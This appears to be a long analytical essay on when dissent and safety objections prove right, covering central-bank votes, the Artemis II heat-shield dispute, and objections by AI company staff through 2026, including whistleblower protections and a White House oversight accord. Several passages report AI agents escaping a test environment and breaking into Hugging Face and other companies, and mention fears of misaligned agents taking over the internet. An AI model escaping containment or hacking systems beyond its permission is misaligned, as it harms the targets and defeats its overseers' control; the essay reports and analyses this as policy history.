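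Sweden's committee was divided least often, at 19% of meetings, and its minorities were correct most often. Britain's was divided at 59% of meetings and scored much lower. This resembles the worked example, where rarer objections are stronger evidence. Hungary doesn't fit the pattern, because its committee was divided at 70% of meetings but scored 67%.

Poland's central bank published its votes at least six weeks late, and they still predicted the next interest rate change, so the votes didn't have to be public to be informative. For several years the Czech central bank published the split without names, and this predicted rate changes about as well as a full record. An agency that published safety objections anonymously might therefore lose little of their value as evidence, although readers could no longer check an objector's track record.

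Committee members aren't fully independent either. Firrell and Reinold (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, model members who weigh their colleagues' information along with their own. In the model by Horváth and colleagues, votes are less informative about future policy when a dominant chair leads the others to a consensus. Horváth and colleagues also cite research showing that members of the US Federal Reserve's committee voiced less dissent once the Fed began to release full transcripts. According to a column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Fed policymakers often disagree deeply although formal dissents are rare. Members can therefore have considerable doubts even when their vote is unanimous.

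### A prediction can come true without being right

The Bank of England's votes in 2026 show how much a dissenter's record depends on when one checks it. In February four of the nine members wanted a cut, according to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026*. War in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and in March all nine voted to hold. In April Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, voted alone for a rise to 4%, as Morningstar's *BoE MPC members see higher rates should energy shock persist* reported. Two members wanted a rise in June and three in July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bank Of England Holds Key Rate In 6-3 MPC Split* (2026). The same three were outvoted again in September. In November the committee voted eight to one to raise the rate to 4%, and the dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted a bigger rise.

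Under the scoring rule, the large minorities in February and July gave the wrong signal and the one in September gave the right one. Pill's April vote doesn't count because he was alone, but about six months later the committee did exactly what he had asked for.

The committee's later adoption of Pill's position doesn't show that he was right in April. Dissenters predict later decisions partly because they tend to vote the same way again, and three dissenters on a nine-member committee need to win over only two colleagues for a majority. They may also persuade colleagues of something false. In November there was still little sign of faster inflation outside the sectors that energy costs affect directly, according to Reuters' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*. The rate rise should reduce inflation, so nobody can observe what inflation would have been without it.

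Conversely, the four who wanted a cut in February may have judged well given what they knew. The Bank then expected inflation to fall back to about its 2% target from April. Their prediction failed because of a war, so its failure is weak evidence that their economic reasoning was wrong.

### The warning about Artemis II

Safety warnings can be easier to check. A warning about NASA's Orion capsule is the best recent example of one that events didn't bear out. In 2022 Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission, and chunks of its heat shield broke off during re-entry. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the shield because the material wasn't permeable enough. The shield already fitted to the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, was even less permeable. NASA kept that shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce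 the time at peak heating.

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut who had left NASA in 2019, spent months trying to persuade NASA to change its plan, which he called "playing Russian roulette", according to Fortune (2026). His main technical complaint was that NASA's computer model could estimate when cracks would start but not how they would grow, as Wattles reported in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had served on an independent team that reviewed the damage, also had serious doubts. He dropped them in January 2026 after engineers showed him that the model's predictions matched laboratory tests and reproduced the cracking on Artemis I.

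Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who took no part in NASA's investigation, thought the mission would probably succeed. He estimated the risk of the shield failing as between one in five and one in 50, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*.

The critics were all reacting to the same damage, so their warnings weren't independent. NASA's managers unanimously supported launching, but they also relied on a shared analysis. Camarda probably lost an earlier job for objecting. He says NASA pushed him out as head of engineering at its Johnson Space Center after he raised safety concerns following the Columbia accident. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere about Artemis, but it isn't evidence about how cracks grow in a heat shield.

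The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) later counted nine places where the shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and found that the shield had performed as predicted.

The safe landing by itself is weak evidence against the warning. A safe landing was 98% likely if the risk was one in 50, and 80% likely even if it was one in five. Someone who had thought the risk was equally likely to be one in five or one in 1,000 should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 44% after the landing. If the risk were one in five, 14 safe flights in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If it were one in 50, it would take about 150 safe flights in a row to be that unlikely.

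NASA has misjudged small risks before. Camarda pointed out to Wattles that in the early 1980s the agency had put the chance of losing a space shuttle on any one flight at roughly one in 100,000. It lost two in 135 flights, or one in 67.5. At that rate, there was about a 70% chance that the 24 flights before Challenger would all be safe.

The shield's condition is much better evidence than the landing, because it bears directly on the process that worried the critics. NASA had predicted that the new path would prevent most of the damage, and it did. Olivas now looks right, and Camarda wrong, about whether NASA understood the problem well enough to fly, though one flight on the new path can't rule out a rare failure.

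Camarda had also expected the crew to come home. His larger fear was that NASA would treat a safe flight as proof that it made decisions well. The worry is reasonable, and Olivas shared it. But a critic who expects success and says beforehand that success won't count should also say what result would change his mind, because otherwise no flight could show that the objection was mistaken.

### What false alarms cost

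Heeding Camarda would have taken time and money. According to Scientific American, replacing the shield would have significantly delayed a mission already years late, or added to its budget. Camarda thought NASA should first test the new path without a crew, which would have required another launch. NASA also told Wattles that changing how it made the shield would introduce new uncertainties.

A simple rule helps to weigh such costs. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *L* the loss if the danger is real, and *C* the cost of stopping, which the firm pays either way. If stopping would prevent the loss, it's worth doing when

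*p* × *L* > *C*

In the open firm, *p* is 24% after an objection, so stopping makes sense if an accident would be more than about four times as bad as a delay. After silence, *p* is 2.3%, and the accident would have to be about 44 times as bad. The objection should therefore change the decision only if an accident would be between about four and 44 times as bad as a delay. An accident that could kill a crew may well be worse than that, and then managers shouldn't go ahead without further checks even if nobody objects.

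The same rule can measure the effect of frightening people into silence. The firm where people are afraid to object gets 216 fewer objections than the open one, but 45 of the missing objections would have been correct. If managers stop for every objection, silence leaves the firm better off only when an accident does less harm than about five delays (216/45 = 4.8), which is true of few safety decisions.

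Too many false alarms also make later warnings less credible. If reviewers objected to 30% of safe decisions instead of 10%, an objection would raise the probability of danger to less than 10%.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. In July 2026 the dissenters at the Bank of England thought that raising rates too early would probably do less harm than waiting too long, according to ActionForex's *BoE Split Widens as Policymakers Debate When—Not Whether—to Fight Inflation*. If they were wrong, the committee could cut rates again at a later meeting. Similarly, NASA can postpone a launch and still fly later, though it can't get back the time and money.

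Managers can often respond to an objection without stopping work. Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the wing, which would have been far less disruptive than abandoning the mission. On the night before Challenger's launch, someone could have plotted temperature against seal damage for every earlier flight whose seals had been inspected, probably in less than an hour.

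## Which objections by AI company staff changed company policy or law?

Staff at an AI company had their clearest success in 2018, when Google promised not to build AI for weapons, though Google withdrew the promise in 2025. People who left OpenAI also helped bring about published safety rules at several developers and, much less directly, laws requiring such rules. In 2026 more than a thousand employees called for the means to slow AI development. Alarming incidents and sympathetic executives were already adding to the pressure for this, so it's hard to say how much difference the employees made.

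### Google's weapons pledge

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to develop software that identifies people and vehicles in drone footage. Google took a contract to help. The contract became widely known when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 had signed the letter by the time The New York Times published it on 4 April. About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned.

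On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published *AI at Google: our principles*, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google therefore met the staff's first demand, though more slowly than they wanted, and part of their second. It's debatable whether the new principles would have prohibited Maven, since Google said its software only flagged images for people to review.

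The protest passes all three tests of influence. The letter came before the principles, which Google promised the protesters while the dispute was still going on. The best evidence on the third test comes from internal emails that journalists obtained. In September 2017 a senior Google scientist urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the contract. Executives were worried about publicity at that stage, and there is no sign that they were planning to restrict weapons work.

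Giving way also cost Google fairly little. Greene told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although the emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year. More money was at stake in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

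On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it wouldn't pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out weapons.

Google's pledge had lasted six years and eight months. The company could drop it by editing a web page, whereas a court has to overrule a precedent in public and a legislature has to pass a bill. Google's staff were also in a weaker position by then. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and a letter from some 200 DeepMind employees against military work had no visible result. Competition with OpenAI and others had also made government contracts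 more attractive.

Staff took up the issue again in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse these uses too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google staff had already won such limits once. At the time of the letter, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

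### Did a safety dispute create Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and other former colleagues. The evidence only partly supports the common account that they walked out over safety.

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei and other departing staff had said their new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The founders of that project, Anthropic, cited concerns about how OpenAI was governed, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was why he left, and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic grew out of a theory he calls a "Race to the Top",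 in which a developer could build AI carefully, succeed, and lead others to copy its precautions.

Concerns about safety probably explain much of the split between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders, along with doubts about OpenAI's leadership and a wish to run a laboratory differently. However, Amodei gave his fullest account almost six years later, when he was running a company that benefits from the story. Nobody has published a 2020 memo showing that the founders proposed a particular safety rule and OpenAI rejected it. The disagreement came before Anthropic's policies, but we can't check whether it was about the issues those policies address.

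### How one company's policy became a legal requirement

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels loosely based on the ones biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a higher level, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place or stop training more powerful models until it did.

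Anthropic developed the policy with help from ARC Evals, a nonprofit group now called METR, which tests what AI models can do. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had left OpenAI at about the same time as Amodei, so former OpenAI staff were involved at both organizations.

The idea spread quickly:

- In December 2023 OpenAI published its own version, the *Preparedness Framework*.
- In May 2024 Google DeepMind followed, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.
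- In July 2025 the European Union issued a voluntary code of practice that includes a safety framework for the most capable models.
- In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law that December.

Amodei says Anthropic's practices reach its rivals through recruiting. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people mention it. This is plausible when researchers are scarce, but it is his own observation and he gives no figures.

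Governments were pushing in the same direction. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on one by then. California's law also drew on a tougher bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and on an expert report that recommended more transparency. On the second test, there is good evidence that lawmakers built on what companies were already doing. On the third, the departures from OpenAI probably brought the frameworks forward by a year or two and gave legislators a working example. Without Anthropic, METR might have found another company willing to go first.

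This sequence went the furthest of the four towards binding law. It resembles the route in which a rival organisation adopts a dissenter's view, except that the dissenters founded the rival themselves.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its commitment to pause even when other developers did not, and promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The company repeated the argument in June, saying that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). In its view, a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

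This is a reasonable argument about pauses, but it counts against the theory Amodei says he founded the company on. Other developers copied the parts of the policy that were relatively easy to adopt, such as testing models and publishing a document, but were much less willing to copy the promise to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

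California's SB 53 didn't prevent the change. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require a pause, and developers can set their own thresholds and weaken them.

No known staff campaign caused this reversal or came close to preventing it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned about two weeks earlier with a letter saying that he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't publicly object to the coming change.

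### What OpenAI did after its safety leaders left

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team was to work out how to do that for systems much more intelligent than humans. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike.

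Both men left in May 2024. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised.

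OpenAI closed the team that week and said it would spread the work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they needed to keep improving their safety work to match each new model, and that they would accept delaying a release if a model hadn't met their standard. They didn't restore the team or announce a new allocation of computing power, so Leike's main complaint led to no visible change.

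Eleven days after the closure, OpenAI's board responded to the bad publicity by setting up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member, so the committee was a rather weak check on him. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee with the power to delay releases, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would have the power to halt releases. This was one of their conditions for not opposing OpenAI's conversion to a new corporate structure.

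The timing suggests that the resignations prompted OpenAI to form the committee, but the evidence on the second test is thin because the company's announcement didn't mention Leike's complaint. OpenAI also had other reasons to act, since the board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and the new directors had promised better governance. The resignations probably had more influence on when the committee was formed than on how it was designed.

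During the November crisis, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and they largely got their way. Leike and three other safety-minded employees apparently didn't sign it, though Leike called on the board to resign. The staff could force a change of direction when nearly all of them threatened to leave together, but the people most worried about safety were a small minority.

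Their departures may have had more effect elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of research there. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team later in 2024 but dissolved that too in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The team's leader said its research was wrapping up.

### The call to slow down

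The sequence of events in 2026 matters because staff, executives and the White House all moved within a few months of one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic backs having an option to slow or pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked other companies |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist argues for slowing down |
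| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 12–13 September | Amodei proposes a three-step plan, and Altman supports it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November | Amodei outlines legislation |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for audits and controls |

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories expected AI to take over much of the work of building its own successors, and feared that competition would stop any company from slowing down. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one immediately. More than 1,200 people signed within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,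 OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total soon passed 1,300.

The letter was an unusual kind of dissent because some company leaders signed it, including Amodei, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). It was addressed to the government, so a chief executive could sign it without promising to change anything at their own company. Signing may still have taken a junior researcher some courage, though probably less than if their boss had refused to sign.

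The letter can't have persuaded Anthropic that an option to slow down was desirable. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that one of the company's co-founders had written seven weeks earlier that it would be good for the world to have one. OpenAI's position changed more noticeably in July, but in the meantime its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

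*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the letter. Altman's account makes the incident a much better explanation, because OpenAI had a specific failure to investigate. The pauses were also short. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

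### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave as well. Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views.

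Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Leaving then suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He predicted that a company under this much pressure eventually would, which makes his warning harder to check than a complaint about a particular test or release.

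Two colleagues who stayed at the company supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said Anthropic was trying its best and that he considered the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

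Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced one that month, but he had already been calling for regulation, and the bill hasn't become law.

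### Did staff change the executives' minds?

Within a week of Coxon's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman said OpenAI would use outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

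Amodei's essay appeared only four or five days after Coxon's post, but its plan was so detailed that work on it probably began before Coxon resigned. Amodei gave two reasons other than Coxon's post: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published the essay, and certainly gave him a larger audience.

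The case that the July letter changed policy is stronger. Amodei borrowed its phrase and linked to its website, which is about as clear as evidence on the second test gets. However, he had also signed the letter, so this doesn't show that his staff persuaded him. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Staff presumably took part in those discussions, but nobody outside the company knows who argued for what.

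Pachocki had published his own view two days before Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes and thought no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He is both a researcher and an executive, so dividing the credit between staff and management is somewhat artificial in his case.

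Competition could also explain part of the change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in the lead has less to lose from a limit that applies to everyone. Amodei argued that coordination would let companies do the safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. The safety concern may still be genuine, as Karpf granted, but competition explains why companies find it much easier to agree to slow down together than to stop alone.

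In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider powers to pace development. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thought AI could be built safely. The proposals go further than the July letter, which was a request only for tools. They remain an outline by one company's chief executive, and no legislature has adopted them.

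### What the White House took up

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Under the accord's four layers of control, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

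The accord has little in common with what the employees requested. It includes no means of slowing development, and President Trump also promised not to stifle the technology the day he presented it. Three weeks earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't pause.

Safety incidents explain the accord's contents better than staff objections do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. It includes a request that companies keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which several models had just done, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The provision for an outside auditor is close to what Amodei had proposed two weeks before. The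 board committee resembles the one OpenAI set up after the Superalignment resignations, but independent board committees are common in large companies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the resignations influenced the accord.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The two employees said the company added no new security measures. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some of its development.

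Events fairly clearly proved those two employees right, and the accord's first layer closely resembles what they had wanted. But the Times didn't publish their story until the day of the signing, so the drafters can't have drawn on the emails unless they had heard about them privately. On present evidence, the objection didn't influence the accord.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House added deadlines on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

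That leaves the companies free to support audits in Washington while opposing mandatory ones elsewhere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. If the accord's measures become law, as its text allows, the auditors' experience over the next year will probably influence the drafters more than the July letter will.

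The White House would very likely have responded to the hacking in a similar way without the staff campaign. The letter had a much smaller effect than the incidents, but it did make it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as limited to a few eccentrics, and it gave executives a phrase to use and some protection from criticism.

### Resignations with no visible result

Most safety-related departures from AI companies haven't led to any publicly visible change. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, publicly gave clear reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly once AI could match humans at most work, and said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company. The attention this drew helped end OpenAI's non-disparagement terms for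 departing staff, but the company's plans for building such AI didn't visibly change.

Two of the eight had reportedly been dismissed for leaking information, so they can't all be counted as resignations over safety. Others left with little or no public explanation. Managers may have known their reasons, but outsiders couldn't cite them when arguing about policy.

In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. She feared that advertising would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules about users' private conversations. Before she left, OpenAI had already promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic that month was broader, covering several crises besides AI, and didn't ask for a particular change.

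Objections may be less likely to change policy when they make no specific demand. The Maven protesters asked Google to cancel a contract and write a policy, so everyone could see whether it had complied. A company can agree with a general warning that the world is in peril without changing what it does. Even specific demands often fail, as Leike's request for computing power did, but they let outsiders judge the company's response.

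### Should safety researchers leave?

In an open letter published in October, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading developers. He argued that safety work at these companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that a responsible company has to build advanced AI before its rivals do, because he thought no company or country was prepared to build it safely.

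Bengio acknowledged that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. He could also offer employees an alternative, because he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. He therefore has an interest in whether they leave, though a less lucrative one than the shares that encourage them to stay.

The best argument for staying is that the companies will probably build these systems anyway, and somebody has to test and monitor them. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railway did not improve when its most demanding customers switched to lorries. If the most cautious researchers leave, their successors may be less willing to object, and managers may hear fewer well-informed complaints. Hubinger and Marks also showed that employees can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic and for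 a few months. By contrast, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

But staying can become a habit, and an employee who would never leave has little bargaining power. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. They resemble the Johnson administration officials who opposed the Vietnam War from within and whose objections everyone learned to discount.

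The argument that someone else would take the job weakens the case for staying as well as the case for leaving. If a replacement would do the work equally well, leaving doesn't slow the company down, and staying doesn't make its models safer. The effect of leaving depends on how hard the person is to replace and what work they do. Coxon trained new models, so his departure took a little effort away from the race. When a researcher who designs tests for dangerous behaviour leaves, that takes effort away from the safeguards. Bengio addressed his advice to people who prioritise safety, many of whom work on safeguards, but his case is much stronger for people who make models more capable.

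The Maven protest suggests that how many employees object, and when, matters more than whether any one person leaves. About a dozen people resigned, but roughly 4,000 signed the letter and stayed, and Google still needed their work. OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to leave together. A company can cope with one resignation every few months much more easily.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that people won't find the political will to restrain AI while they can't see what is happening inside the companies. He wanted stricter incident reporting and independent checks on whether companies meet adequate safety standards. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. If they get the access Amodei promised, they will see much of what employees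 see without depending on the company for promotion or shares. They will still depend on it for access unless a law gives them that right.

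## How are dissenters at AI companies heard, protected or punished?

Staff at AI companies can criticise their employers more safely than they could in early 2024, and California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns. But no leading developer has published a rule that lets an objector delay a release, and American law still gives little protection to an employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of the law.

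### What it cost to leave OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. Much of their pay had come as equity, and if they refused to sign, the company could cancel even their vested equity, the part they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

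Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Few people would give up that much money to keep the right to criticize the company, so the public heard from few critics, and those few were easy to dismiss as a fringe.

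Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, but Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. Within a week the company told former staff that it wouldn't cancel vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo apparently kept the equity he had risked.

OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by excluding them from share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. In June 2024 OpenAI promised to treat former employees the same as current ones. Anthropic had a similar but milder problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

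### Four requests

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, made four requests of AI companies:

| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't use contracts or equity to stop people criticising the company over risks | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic |
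| Provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met, but without the independent body |
| Let staff discuss risks openly if they protect trade secrets | Partly met, and in dispute since October 2026 |
| Don't punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met by company policy, though EU law protects some of them |

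The letter deserves less credit for the first two than its timing suggests. OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms almost two weeks earlier because of Vox's reporting and Kokotajlo's refusal, and had announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The letter's more original contribution was the idea of an independent body with enough expertise to assess a concern.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the letter or the related interviews. Kokotajlo's only concrete example was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that it had run small early tests without review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The example was therefore stronger than it first appeared, although it described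 a breach of procedure rather than a disaster. The signatories' confidentiality agreements could also explain the lack of detail.

The exit terms had a clearer influence on legislators. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, because its public statements didn't match reports of its actions. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later sponsored a federal bill on AI whistleblowers, complained about non-disclosure terms that stop people from going to Congress, according to Whistleblower Network News.

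### Where an objection goes inside the company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, lets employees take concerns to a manager, legal or personnel staff, or an anonymous hotline, and they remain free to contact government agencies. Decisions about dangerous capabilities follow a separate process. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The board also has a safety committee, which *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) described when Altman left it. The committee can delay a release, but an employee can't and has to hope that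 the concern reaches a committee member in time.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the company might be breaking it. Complaints about that officer could go to a board member. The policy also required the officer to brief the board on serious cases and general trends, and it ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

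However, this channel was for reporting breaches of the policy. In February 2026, an employee who thought Anthropic should keep its promise to pause had no breach to report, because the company was changing the rule. Such an employee could still argue with colleagues, as people at Anthropic evidently do, but nobody had to record the argument or reply to it.

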